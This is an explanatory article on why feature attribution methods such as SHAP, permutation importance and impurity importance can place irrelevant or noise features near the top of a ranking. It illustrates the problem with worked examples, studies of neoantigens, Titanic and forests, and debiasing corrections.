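# Why feature attribution rankings place irrelevant features near the top, and how to detect it

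## What does a feature ranking claim, and when is it wrong?

Feature attribution methods score how much each input, or feature, contributes to a machine-learning model's predictions. The features may be the columns of a table, the pixels of an image or the words of a text. A score can apply to one prediction (a local attribution) or to the model's predictions overall (a global attribution). Sorting the features by the size of their scores produces a ranking.

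People use these rankings to check whether a model relies on something it should not, such as race or gender, to look for new associations in scientific data, and to choose what to change to get a different outcome (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, *Explainable AI needs formalization*, 2026). Each use depends on the features near the top being the ones that matter, and quite often they are not. Columns of random numbers, features with hardly any information about the target, and features that the model never reads can all rank near the top. Whether a high rank is an error depends on what the reader takes it to mean, because "matters" has several meanings, and even in very simple data a feature can matter in one sense but not another.

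### From a table to a ranking

Four rented flats each have a size, a registry size and a lottery number. The registry size is the land registry's record of the flat's size and matches it exactly. The lottery number is drawn at random.

| Flat | Size (m²) | Registry size (m²) | Lift | Lottery number | Monthly rent (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 0 | 3 | 400 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 1 | 7 | 500 |
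| C | 80 | 80 | 0 | 7 | 800 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 1 | 3 | 900 |

The rent is the target. Four rows are too few to learn from, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose the same pattern holds across the whole city: rent is always €10 per square metre plus €100 for a lift, half the flats of each size have a lift, and the lottery numbers are unrelated to everything else.

A learning algorithm searches for a function f that predicts the rent from the other columns. One function that fits perfectly is f = 10 × size + 100 × lift. Once training has fixed f, an attribution method examines it, sometimes together with the data, and returns the scores that become the ranking. Something can go wrong at each step, but a person reading the ranking sees only the final result. The rows may contain accidental patterns, the algorithm may build one of them into f, and the method may misdescribe f.

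### How the main methods compute a score

The simplest score is the gradient, ∂f/∂xⱼ, which measures how fast the output changes as feature j changes slightly. For the flats, it is 10 for size and 100 for lift. Lift ranks first only because one unit of lift is a whole lift, while one unit of size is one square metre. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, therefore class gradients as measures of sensitivity, unsuited to dividing a prediction among the features. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the feature's value. For flat D, this gives 800 for size and 100 for lift, so size ranks first.

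Both scores look at f only in the immediate neighbourhood of one input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason the output is 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, picks a baseline input x′ (a black image, say) and adds up the gradients along the straight line from x′ to x:

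IGⱼ(x) = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xⱼ dα

The scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), and a feature scores exactly zero if f does not depend on it. Koenen and Wright point out that a feature with a large score under one baseline can look irrelevant under another. If the baseline for flat D is the average flat, with 60 m² and half a lift, size scores 200 and lift scores 50. If the baseline is flat C, size scores zero, because both flats have 80 m², and lift scores 100.

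LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs no gradients. It creates many altered versions of one input by switching some of its features off, for instance by replacing a patch of an image with the average of the neighbouring patches. It runs f on each version and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to versions closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) expresses this as finding the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L is the squared mismatch between g and f, π holds the closeness weights and Ω is a penalty on complexity.

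Lundberg and Lee's own method, SHAP, estimates Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games. It reveals the features one at a time, records how much each one shifts the expected output, and averages over every possible order:

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S of features that leave out j, and p is the number of features. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before j. The value function v(S) is the output the model is taken to give when only the features in S are known. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that split a prediction into a sum of feature scores, only this one has three properties: the scores add up to the prediction, an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model increases that feature's contribution.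 *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that this uniqueness holds only for a fixed v. More than one choice of v is reasonable. For a linear model with independent features, the formula simplifies to weight × (value − mean). Flat D gets 10 × (80 − 60) = 200 for size and 100 × (1 − 0.5) = 50 for lift, which add up to the €250 gap between its predicted rent of €900 and the average of €650.

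Permutation importance is global from the start, and it uses the target. It shuffles one column, so that each flat gets some flat's value at random, and measures how much the model's error rises. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, write it as

PFIⱼ = E[L(Y, f(x̃ⱼ, x₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(x))]

where L is the error measure, Y the target, x̃ⱼ the shuffled feature and x₋ⱼ all the others. With squared error, averaged over all possible shuffles, size scores 80,000 and lift 5,000. The order agrees with SHAP's, but the ratio is sixteen to one where SHAP's is four to one, because the errors enter squared.

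Impurity importance exists only for decision trees and forests of them. A tree routes each row through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the size exceeds 60 m², and the algorithm picks each question to reduce the spread of the target within the resulting groups as much as possible. A feature's importance is the total reduction from the questions about it, averaged over the trees in a forest. Among the four flats, a first split on size cuts the variance of the rents from 42,500 to 2,500, and a split on lift within each group removes the rest, so size scores 40,000 and lift 2,500. But a first split on registry size would have reduced the variance just as much, and so would a second split on lottery number, because the lottery numbers differ within each pair of flats. Which column is credited with each reduction therefore depends on how the software breaks ties.

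Gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP give each feature a separate score for every row. To turn these into a global ranking, people usually average the absolute values of each feature's scores over the rows. Without the absolute values, the SHAP scores for size (−200, −200, 200 and 200) would average to zero. With them, size gets 200, lift gets 50 and the other two columns get zero. Ewald and colleagues note that a SHAP ranking made this way does not use the true target, which here is the rent column. A model that predicts badly can therefore produce a ranking that looks as orderly as a good model's.

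### Five senses of "irrelevant"

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) argue in *Null importance* that we can't say whether a feature, such as the registry size in the example city, is irrelevant until we specify the kind of relevance we mean. They define zero relevance for each kind.

A feature is functionally irrelevant if changing it never changes the output of the model f for any input, including inputs that never occur in the data. Local versions require this only near one input. The next two senses are statistical and don't involve the model. A feature is marginally irrelevant if knowing it alone gives no information about the target, or I(Xⱼ; Y) = 0, where I is mutual information. It is conditionally irrelevant if it adds no information about the target once all the other features are known, or I(Xⱼ; Y | X₋ⱼ) = 0. A feature is irrelevant in the risk-based sense if the lowest achievable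 prediction error, for a given class of models and error measure, is the same with or without it. It is causally irrelevant if intervening to set it to a different value would leave the distribution of the target unchanged.

An exact copy is enough to pull these apart.

| Sense of relevance | Size | Registry size |
|---|---|---|
| Functional, if f = 10 × size + 100 × lift | relevant | irrelevant |
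| Functional, if f = 5 × size + 5 × registry size + 100 × lift | relevant | relevant |
| Marginal | relevant | relevant |
| Conditional | irrelevant | irrelevant |
| Risk-based | irrelevant | irrelevant |
| Causal | relevant | irrelevant |

The two versions of f give the same prediction for every flat that exists, so no amount of data could favour one over the other. They differ only on a flat with 80 m² in one column and 40 m² in the other, and no such flat exists. The functional status of the registry size therefore depends on which version training happened to produce. The conditional and risk-based rows make even the true size irrelevant, because either column can be dropped as long as the other stays, though dropping both would ruin the predictions. The causal row relies on knowing that building an extension raises the rent and correcting a typing error at the registry does not, which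 no calculation on these columns could establish.

Other small examples separate the remaining pairs. If the target is whether two fair coin tosses differ, each toss alone is uninformative and so marginally irrelevant, but the two together determine the target, so each is conditionally relevant. Or suppose the target is the square of a feature that ranges from −1 to 1, and the square is added as a second column. The second column is conditionally irrelevant because it carries no information beyond the first, but it is risk-relevant for linear models because they cannot predict well without it. A cause that acts only through a measured intermediate step is causally relevant but conditionally irrelevant, because the intermediate step already contains all the information the cause provides about the target.

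Methods differ in which of these senses their scores track. Integrated Gradients follows the functional one and guarantees that a functionally irrelevant feature scores zero, but a zero score can also come from positive and negative gradients that cancel along the path. Raskutti and colleagues' analysis shows that impurity importance tracks no single sense. Ewald and colleagues state more generally that no score can give insight into more than one type of association at a time. *xplainfi* (2026), which presents a software package for these methods, adds that error-based scores measure a model's reliance on a feature under one particular way of removing it, rather than statistical dependence in general.

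A simulation by Raskutti and colleagues shows how much the assessment of a ranking depends on the definition of irrelevance. They computed scores on ten kinds of synthetic data, then judged the same scores under different definitions. In one set-up, the features came in nearly identical pairs and the true function used both members. Integrated Gradients and permutation importance gave large scores to the near-copies. Those scores describe the function correctly but mislead someone who wants to know which columns could be removed. Every data set also held twelve columns of pure noise, which were irrelevant under every definition because, for nearly all the methods, the researchers used the true function in place of a trained model. A model that has to learn from data might use the noise columns.

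### Weak predictors and weakly relevant features

*Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem* (John, Kohavi and Pfleger, 1994) introduced the term "weakly relevant" after finding that existing definitions of relevance gave strange results on simple examples. In the paper, a feature is strongly relevant if the best possible predictor would lose accuracy without it. A feature is weakly relevant if the best possible predictor could do without it, but it would help if certain other features were missing. All other features are irrelevant. A weakly relevant feature is therefore different from a weak predictor, which is a feature that carries only a little information about the target.

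Their test case has five yes-or-no features. X₄ is always the opposite of X₂, X₅ is always the opposite of X₃, and the target is whether X₁ and X₂ differ. X₁ is strongly relevant, X₂ and X₄ are weakly relevant because either can replace the other, and X₃ and X₅ are irrelevant.

In the flats example, how relevant a feature is doesn't match how well it predicts the rent. The lift explains only about 6% of the variance in rents, so it is a weak predictor, but it is strongly relevant because nothing can replace it. The registry size predicts the rent as well as the size does, yet it is only weakly relevant. *The All Relevant Feature Selection using Random Forest* (2011) describes Madelon, an artificial benchmark with twenty relevant features among several hundred irrelevant ones. Five of the twenty are coordinates of a point and the other fifteen are combinations of those coordinates, so all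 twenty are weakly relevant. A ranking with a weakly relevant feature at the top may therefore be right about the information that feature carries. A ranking that puts a weak predictor above a strong one is misleading, at least if the reader takes the order to reflect information about the target.

These definitions refer to an ideal predictor, so a feature that is irrelevant under them can still be useful to an actual learning algorithm, which falls short of that ideal. Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, describe a classifier that compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold fixed at zero. A column that always equals one carries no information and is irrelevant by every definition they consider. This classifier still needs the column, because its weight acts as an adjustable threshold. They expect such cases to be rare in practice.

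### Two failures that look alike

Suppose the tree algorithm broke its ties the wrong way and split first on size and then on the lottery number. The tree fits all four rents exactly. Its impurity importance is 40,000 for size, 2,500 for the lottery number and zero for lift. These values describe the tree accurately, because it does use the lottery number. But its predictions will be €100 out on about half of the new flats with those two numbers.

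Real algorithms readily use irrelevant features. Kohavi and John ran C4.5, a standard decision-tree program, on an artificial problem in which three features are irrelevant by construction. Five of the fifteen questions in the resulting tree were about irrelevant features. The error rate fell from 24.3% to 11.1% when the program received only the three relevant features.

The earlier model, f = 10 × size + 100 × lift, does not use the registry size. One version of SHAP, with a value function that infers unknown features from known ones, splits the credit for size equally between the two size columns. For flat D, each gets 100 and lift gets 50, so the unused registry size ranks above lift, which the model uses. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, produced the same effect with health-survey records of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to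 predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. This version of SHAP still gave body mass index credit because it is correlated with features that the model uses.

On a bar chart, the lottery number and the registry size would both appear as misleadingly tall bars, but they lead to different mistakes. The tree does use the lottery number, so its ranking is right about the model, but a reader who concludes that lottery numbers are related to rents is wrong about the data. The registry size is informative about rents, but f does not read it, so a reader who concludes from the SHAP ranking that it does is wrong about the model. More data or a better-trained model may remove the lottery number from the top of the ranking, whereas a different attribution method would remove it only by misreporting what the tree uses. Correcting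 the registry size's rank requires a different attribution method, because f already ignores that feature.

It is hard to tell whether the model or the attribution method is at fault. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that no empirical test they could think of could distinguish between a faulty model, a faulty attribution method, and side effects of altering the inputs, so they started from axioms instead.

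Chen and colleagues distinguish attributions that are true to the model from attributions that are true to the data, and argue that neither kind is better in general. A rejected loan applicant needs attributions that are true to the model. Using a model of loan defaults, the researchers set each applicant's top-ranked features to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking gave credit only to features the model used. Attributions that are true to the data are better for a biologist looking for genes. The researchers took real measurements of 1,000 genes, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, and trained a model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. The ranking that spread credit to correlated genes, including ones the model had dropped, recovered more of the 40 at each position in the list.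 If an analyst has the predictions but cannot run the model, only attributions that are true to the data are possible, and *ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents a method for such cases.

Haufe and colleagues are less satisfied with this division. They think most uses of rankings require knowledge of the data, which a description of the model function does not supply. They show that many popular methods give credit to features independent of the target, including suppressors, which help a model only by cancelling noise in another feature. They also doubt that "the model uses this feature" is always a clear statement. A counterexample that Ewald and colleagues built for another purpose supports this doubt. Let x₂ be an exact copy of x₁, let the target be unrelated to both, and let the model be f = x₁ − x₂. The output is zero on every row that can occur, whatever the value of x₁. Shuffling x₁ breaks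 the match between the columns, so the expected squared error rises from 1 to 3 and x₁ gets a permutation importance of 2. x₁ is relevant in the functional sense because the formula for f contains it, but its value never affects a prediction on real data.

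## How can a column with no information reach the top of a ranking?

In the flats example, the lottery number received credit because the tree was trained on only four rows. More rows do not always solve the problem, as a study of cancer vaccines illustrates. These vaccines contain neoantigens, short protein fragments (peptides) that a tumour produces because of its mutations. In *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction*, González (2026) trained twelve families of models to predict which neoantigens provoke an immune response.

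The data covered 199 peptides with laboratory results: 129 had provoked a response and 70 had not. Each peptide had seven features: its length, three descriptions of where the mutation sits, the type of tumour, the gene it came from, and its HLA allele, the variant of the molecule that displays the peptide on a cell's surface. The allele column had 31 distinct values, and the gene column had 173, almost one for every peptide.

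González computed SHAP values for all twelve families and worked out each feature's share of the total. The most important feature was not the same in every family.

| Models | Gene's share of SHAP value | HLA allele's share |
|---|---|---|
| Five families that give each gene its own weight (three linear models, a support vector machine, a small neural network) | 68.7% to 81.7% | 8.4% to 14.3% |
| Six tree-based families | 0.0% to 3.7% | 36.9% to 59.7% |
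| Nearest neighbours | 20.4% | 23.2% |

To find out which ranking to believe, González removed the gene column and retrained all the models. He scored them by balanced accuracy on held-out data, which is the average of the success rates on the two classes, so guessing scores 0.5. The mean over the twelve families fell from 0.719 to 0.714, and six families did slightly better without the gene. Linear discriminant analysis lost the most, falling from 0.760 to 0.713, but its score had a standard deviation of 0.100 across the five held-out parts of the data. Removing the HLA allele as well lowered every family's score and reduced the mean to 0.629. The gene column is therefore close to irrelevant in the risk-based sense for these models and this amount of data, although it ranked first in five of the twelve rankings.

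González then shuffled the gene labels among the peptides to remove any information they carried about the response, refitted the models and recomputed the SHAP shares. After five such shuffles, the real and shuffled columns had about the same share in four of the models. The ratio of the real column's share to the shuffled column's was 1.00 for logistic regression, 1.04 for linear discriminant analysis, 0.98 for the third linear model and 1.01 for the neural network. The ratio for the support vector machine was 1.45, but its shuffled runs varied implausibly little, so González drew no conclusion from it.

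### How a coefficient memorises a row

Linear models need numbers, so software usually turns a column of names into one column of zeros and ones for each name, which is called one-hot encoding. The gene column becomes 173 columns, each with its own coefficient. Only three genes occur more than twice in the data, so 153 of the 173 must occur exactly once. The coefficient for each of those 153 genes affects the prediction for a single peptide.

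Logistic regression adds up the coefficients that apply to a peptide and converts the sum into a probability p. Training balances two aims, fitting the labels and keeping the coefficients small, by minimising

½ Σ w² + C · (misfit to the labels)

where a larger C puts more emphasis on the fit. If a gene occurs in one row only, and that row has the label y (1 for a response, 0 for none), setting the derivative for the gene's coefficient to zero gives

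w = C (y − p)

Since p is always between 0 and 1, w is positive if that one peptide provoked a response and negative if it didn't, so the sign of the coefficient records the peptide's label. If the other features alone would give a responder a prediction of 50%, C = 1 gives a coefficient of about 0.4 and raises the prediction to 60%. C = 10 raises it to 84%.

González's logistic regression used C = 0.1, which by this formula should have allowed almost no memorising. However, the linear models received standardised features, which are columns rescaled to have a standard deviation of one. A column with a single 1 among 199 rows has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so rescaling turns that 1 into about 14. The coefficient can then be fourteen times smaller for the same effect, and because the penalty depends on the square of the coefficient, it becomes almost 200 times smaller. If the gene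 columns were standardised too, one gene could move a prediction from 50% to roughly 90%.

SHAP then compares the model's output for a peptide when its gene is known with the average output when other peptides' genes take its place. For a responder, the known gene has a positive coefficient, while the substitutes have a mixture of positive and negative coefficients, so the gene gets a large positive score. For a non-responder, it gets a large negative score. Averaging the absolute values prevents these scores from cancelling out. In linear discriminant analysis, the gene's SHAP values fell into two clusters of large magnitude with little in between, the pattern that memorised yes-or-no labels would produce.

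All of this depends on computing the SHAP values on the rows that trained the model, as González did. A new peptide usually comes from a gene that was not in the training data, so all 173 gene columns are zero and none of the memorised coefficients applies. This must happen for at least 153 of the 199 peptides when they are held out, which explains why the column adds so little to held-out accuracy.

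It also explains the result of the shuffling. After a shuffle, most peptides still have a gene that no other peptide shares, so the refitted model stores their labels under different gene names. If every value in a column were unique, shuffling would change only the names, and the ratio would be one, apart from the effect of other changes to the data. This would be true even if genes strongly influenced the immune response. So the ratio shows that the gene column's SHAP share isn't evidence that the column contains information, but not that genes are unimportant.

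The HLA results show that this control can also miss an informative feature. In the six tree-based families, the real allele column earned between 2.31 and 4.30 times the share of its shuffled version. In linear discriminant analysis it did no better than its shuffled version, yet removing it after the gene column had been removed lowered that model's balanced accuracy from 0.713 to 0.649. One likely reason is that SHAP shares add up to 100%, so a memorised column that takes 80% leaves only 20% for all the others, which makes an informative one harder to distinguish. González also shuffled the gene, allele and tumour columns together, so each column's ratio partly reflects the effect of shuffling the other two.

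### Why noise always earns impurity credit

Forests can give credit to noise in a different way, through impurity importance. Suppose a tree divides a group of rows in two. Let a and b be the fractions of the rows that go left and right, and let μ_a and μ_b be the average target on each side. The reduction in variance is

Δ = a · b · (μ_a − μ_b)²

This can't be negative, and it is zero only if the two averages are exactly equal. Even if the splitting feature is a column of random numbers, the averages on the two sides will almost always differ a little by chance. The feature gets credit for that difference, and no later split can take it away. (For a yes-or-no target, the usual Gini impurity is the same quantity up to a constant factor.)

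We can calculate how much credit a noise feature gets by chance. If a tree splits a group on a noise feature at a point fixed in advance, the expected reduction in impurity is σ²/N, where σ² is the variance of the target and N is the number of rows in the group. Impurity importance weights each reduction by the group's share of the data, N/n, where n is the total number of rows, so the split earns σ²/n on average. This amount is the same for large groups near the top of the tree and small groups near the bottom. A tree that keeps splitting until each row has its own leaf makes n − 1 splits. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* that if all the features are noise, their credit adds up to the whole variance of the target.

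A real tree tries all the available splits and keeps the best, which favours features that offer many. An unordered feature with k categories can be divided into two groups in 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1 ways, which gives one way for two categories, seven for four, 511 for ten and more than half a million for twenty. A continuous feature measured on 120 rows offers 119 cut points. *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2007) compares this to running many statistical tests and reporting only the best result. The more splits a noise feature offers, the more likely one of them is to look good by chance. The tree then chooses that feature more often, including for early splits that affect many rows.

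Random forests are known for resisting overfitting because individual trees' errors on new rows tend to cancel when averaged. Loecher (2020), in *Unbiased Variable Importance for Random Forests*, argues that this protects only the predictions. The impurity credits are all positive, so they don't cancel, and averaging them over hundreds of trees makes the estimate of the credit for noise more stable but no smaller.

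### A bound on the credit that noise can collect

Li and colleagues proved how large the total credit to noise features can become. Let G₀(T) be the sum of the impurity importances of all noise features in a tree T. Then

E [ max G₀(T) ] ≤ C · d · log(np) / m

The maximum is over all trees with at least m rows in every leaf and at most d splits on any path from top to bottom. The data have n rows and p features, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on any of these numbers (it is unrelated to the C of logistic regression).

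The d log(np) comes from the number of different groups of rows that a tree could form. Each group results from at most d splits, and each split picks one of p features and one of about n cut points, so there are at most about (np)ᵈ possible groups. The largest of many chance results grows with the logarithm of how many there are, and the logarithm of (np)ᵈ is d log(np). We divide by m, the smallest group size allowed, because differences between averages are larger in small groups.

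The minimum leaf size, m, affects the bound by far the most. With 1,000 rows, going from 50 features to 5,000 raises log(np) from about 11 to about 15, while raising m from 1 to 100 divides the bound by 100 and also makes the trees shallower. Li and colleagues expect noise features to receive little credit once m exceeds √n. They also proved that when there is no signal and the leaves are large enough, the worst tree gives noise features at least log p/(Cm) of credit, so the upper bound can't be improved by much. If all features are categorical with a limited number of categories, log(np) shrinks to log p because adding rows no longer adds cut points.

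The theorem assumes that the noise features are independent of one another and of the relevant features, that the predictable part of the target is bounded and the errors around it are normally distributed, and that each tree trains on rows drawn without replacement. It concerns the worst possible tree, so a typical tree may give noise features less credit. The bound is of little use when each leaf holds a single row, because the total credit can never exceed the variance of the target anyway.

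### Passenger numbers and shuffled columns

Strobl and colleagues used simulated data to demonstrate the bias toward many-valued columns. They generated 120 rows with a yes-or-no target and five features, one continuous and the others with two, four, ten and twenty categories. In one version, none of the features was related to the target, yet across 1,000 repetitions impurity importance strongly favoured the continuous feature and those with many categories.

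In another version, the two-category feature was informative, with the target positive for 30% of the rows in one category and 70% in the other. Its average impurity importance was barely higher than when it was noise, and it did not stand out from the four useless features. Loecher repeated the experiment with a slightly weaker signal (35% and 65%) and found that the only informative feature had the lowest average score of the five.

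Permutation importance did better, because random forests normally compute it on rows that a tree did not train on. The noise features scored about zero on average, but the scores of those with many categories varied so much that one could rank first in a single run. Permutation importance from a standard forest ranked the informative feature first in 93% of runs with the strongest signal and 19% with the weakest (45% against 55%), which is about the same as picking one of the five features at random.

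Loecher found the same pattern in two well-known real data sets. In the first, the task is to predict which passengers of the *Titanic* survived. Loecher trained a forest on age, sex, ticket class and passenger ID, which is a serial number. Impurity importance ranked the ID third of the four, above a feature with a plausible connection to survival, and shuffling the IDs did not change this. In the second, the task is to predict which of 876 sites in the RNA of the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana* the plant edits. This data set has 43 features, nearly all with four categories. Loecher added a shuffled copy of one of the two continuous features, an estimate of folding energy, and the copy ranked fourth out of 44.

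The accidental splits also make the model less accurate. In the strong-signal version of the experiment by Strobl and colleagues, the standard forest misclassified 40% of new rows, whereas a model that used only the informative feature would have misclassified 30%. An alternative forest that they recommend misclassified 34%. It chooses the feature for each split with a statistical test that accounts for the number of categories, so a feature gains no advantage from having more possible splits. It also draws the rows for each tree without replacement. The usual method draws with replacement, which duplicates some rows and omits others. This exaggerates accidental associations, especially for features with many categories. With both changes, permutation importance ranked the informative feature first in 99% of runs for the strongest signal but only 37% for the weakest.

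### Why the trees gave the gene no credit

The gene had almost no importance in the tree models in González's study, although a bias toward columns with many values would be expected to increase it. González does not test why, but the models' settings may explain it.

One-hot encoding turned the gene feature into 173 columns, and each column allowed only one split, between the peptides from one gene and all the rest. For most genes, that split would put a single peptide alone in a leaf. The random forest required at least three peptides per leaf, so it could use only the three genes with three or more peptides. The single decision tree required five, which left one gene. The chosen version of LightGBM, a method that builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors, required ten, which left none. The gene feature's share of the SHAP value in these three models was 2.1%, 0.0% and 0.0%.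 Its share was 3.7% in AdaBoost, the highest of any tree-based family. AdaBoost works in a similar way to LightGBM and had no listed minimum, but each of its trees made just one split, and a split that separates a single peptide from 198 others seldom beats one on a common HLA allele.

The passenger ID entered Loecher's forest as one numeric column, which a tree could split at hundreds of points, and split again further down. The forests in these experiments also grew deep trees, which can keep splitting until the groups are very small. Strobl and colleagues' software treated each categorical feature as a whole and could sort its categories into any two groups. If González's trees had handled the gene column that way, a single split could have sent the genes of nearly all the responders to one side and fitted most of the labels, even with a minimum leaf size of ten. The encoding is therefore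 much of the reason the gene ranked low in the tree-based models.

In an earlier neoantigen study that González discusses, Müller and colleagues replaced each category with its proportion of positive cases in the training data. González argues that the inflated SHAP share can't occur with this encoding, because each column has one coefficient however many categories it contains. But if a category occurs only once, its proportion is that row's label, 0 or 1, so without further safeguards a model could get the label directly from the column.

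### Scoring splits on rows the tree has not used

The simplest remedy is to require larger leaves, but the forest then misses finer patterns. Another remedy is to keep the same forest and compute the importance from different rows. When a forest draws rows with replacement, each tree leaves out about 37% of them, called its out-of-bag rows.

Recomputing the reduction in impurity on the out-of-bag rows isn't enough, because the formula for Δ squares the difference between the two averages. The new score is therefore positive even if the difference has the opposite sign to the one in training. Li and colleagues found a better method by rewriting impurity importance. Let fₖ(x) be the amount by which the splits on feature k raise or lower the tree's prediction for row x. They proved that the impurity importance of feature k is the average of fₖ(x) · y over the training rows, where y is the target.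 Their corrected score takes the same average over the out-of-bag rows, with fₖ unchanged.

The tree that split the flats on size and then on the lottery number shows the difference. Its lottery splits lower the predicted rent by €50 for two of the flats and raise it by €50 for the other two. The average of fₖ · y over the four flats is 2,500, which is the impurity importance of the lottery number. In four new flats, the lottery numbers might be reversed, so that the flat the tree predicts to be cheaper in each pair is the more expensive one. Recomputing the impurity importance on these flats gives 2,500 again, while Li and colleagues' score gives −2,500. Over many new flats, their score averages zero.

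They tested this on simulated data with 1,000 rows and 50 features, the first with two distinct values, the second with three, and so on up to 51. Five features, drawn at random from the ten with the fewest values, determined the probability of a yes-or-no target, and the other 45 were noise. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen relevant feature ranks above a randomly chosen noise feature. A random ranking scores 0.5. With single-row leaves, impurity importance scored 0.12, so it usually ranked noise features above relevant ones. Recomputing the impurity on out-of-bag rows raised this only to 0.18, while the corrected score reached 0.76. Requiring 100 rows per leaf raised ordinary impurity importance to 0.63.

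The gap was smaller in a test with real features, which were measurements of 80 molecules at 3,912 places in the fruit-fly genome. Li and colleagues again simulated the target from five features and shuffled the rest. With single-row leaves, impurity importance reached 0.60 and the corrected score reached 0.87.

Loecher's own correction adds a penalty when the proportion of positive cases in a group differs between training and out-of-bag rows. It reduces the score of the *Titanic* passenger ID to zero or below. Negative scores can be awkward to explain, though Loecher suggests setting them to zero if they are not of interest. A larger problem is that the scores of noise features with many categories still vary widely from run to run, because each category has few rows. A correction that is right on average can therefore still leave a noise feature near the top of a particular ranking. The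 results also depend on the size of the penalty, which affected the importance of the two real folding-energy features in the *Arabidopsis* data.

### Shrinking SHAP values

SHAP has a similar weakness in forests. Another paper by Loecher, *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (2020), applied it to the five-feature simulation and the *Titanic* data. SHAP favoured the columns with many values, though less than impurity importance did. It also gave the passenger ID a score clearly above zero.

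Computing SHAP on out-of-bag rows did not remove the ID's score. SHAP measures how far a feature moves the prediction, whether or not the move is in the right direction. A tree that has learned that passengers numbered 300 to 310 survived will also raise its prediction for an unseen passenger numbered 305. Taking the absolute value counts that increase as importance even if the passenger died. The ID's score disappeared when Loecher multiplied each out-of-bag SHAP value by the target before averaging, which is essentially what Li and colleagues do for impurity.

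A new peptide usually has a gene for which the model has no coefficient, so held-out SHAP values for the gene column should be small. With a numeric ID, however, a new passenger's value always falls between those of old passengers.

Loecher (2023), in *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests*, proposes a correction that also works for individual predictions. It has four steps:

1. Split the data into two halves and train a separate forest on each.
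2. For the rows in one half, compute SHAP values from the forest that trained on them and from the forest that did not.
3. For each feature, fit a straight line that predicts the held-out SHAP values from the in-sample ones.
4. Multiply the feature's in-sample SHAP values by the slope of that line.

If a feature reflects a real pattern, both forests should learn it, so their SHAP values agree and the slope is close to one. The slope is close to zero if the pattern arose by chance in one half of the data, because the other forest will not reproduce it. In a simulation with 240 rows, where only the two-category feature was informative, the in-sample values explained 91% of the variance of the held-out values for that feature and at most 5% for each of the others. A final rescaling makes the scores for each row add up to the prediction again.

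The effect on single explanations can be large. For *Titanic* passenger 42, ordinary SHAP gave the ID the second-largest influence on the predicted chance of survival and ranked ticket class fourth, far behind. After shrinking, the ID's contribution was tiny. Age's contribution also shrank, although age presumably had some real effect. The method can therefore reduce the scores of useful features when the two forests learn different patterns for them.

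Loecher adds that the original scores are biased only if the reader wants to learn about the data. The forest does use the passenger ID, which an auditor relying on the shrunk values could miss.

### Putting an interval around each SHAP value

*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that needs no second forest or held-out rows. It keeps the splits of each tree fixed and calculates how far a SHAP value could move if a few extra rows with unknown labels arrived in the tree's leaves. A leaf with N rows, of which k are positive, predicts k/N. With m extra rows, the prediction could range from k/(N + m) to (k + m)/(N + m). One extra row gives a range of 0.328 to 0.344 for a leaf with 20 positives among 60 rows, but 0.5 to 1 for a leaf whose only row is positive. SHAP values that depend on tiny leaves therefore get wide intervals.

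Zhu and colleagues rank features by the smallest absolute value in each interval, averaged over the rows, which lowers the scores of fragile features more than those of stable ones. In their tests, they allowed two extra rows. They also define a version that uses the largest absolute value, for people who would rather keep a useless feature than lose a useful one.

They tested both on the simulation with 50 features, as Loecher did in 2023. The AUC values from the three studies are below. A dash means the study did not report that score.

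| Score | Li and colleagues | Loecher | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impurity importance | 0.12 | 0.10 | – |
| Out-of-bag impurity, corrected | 0.76 | – | – |
| Permutation importance | 0.49 | 0.65 | – |
| SHAP | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| SHAP on out-of-bag rows | – | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Shrunk SHAP | – | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Interval SHAP, smallest value | – | – | 0.83 |
| Interval SHAP, largest value | – | – | 0.81 |

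The smallest-value score was only 0.01 above ordinary SHAP, and the averages cover five repetitions, so this is hardly evidence of an improvement. Zhu and colleagues describe the score as a proxy for stability and note that it doesn't test whether an attribution carries over to new data. Two extra rows can show that a prediction depends on a small leaf, but not that the split above it arose by chance, because the method never reconsiders the splits. The intervals do seem to measure stability. In forests, features with wider intervals also tended to have SHAP values that changed more when the researchers retrained the model on resampled data, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.92.

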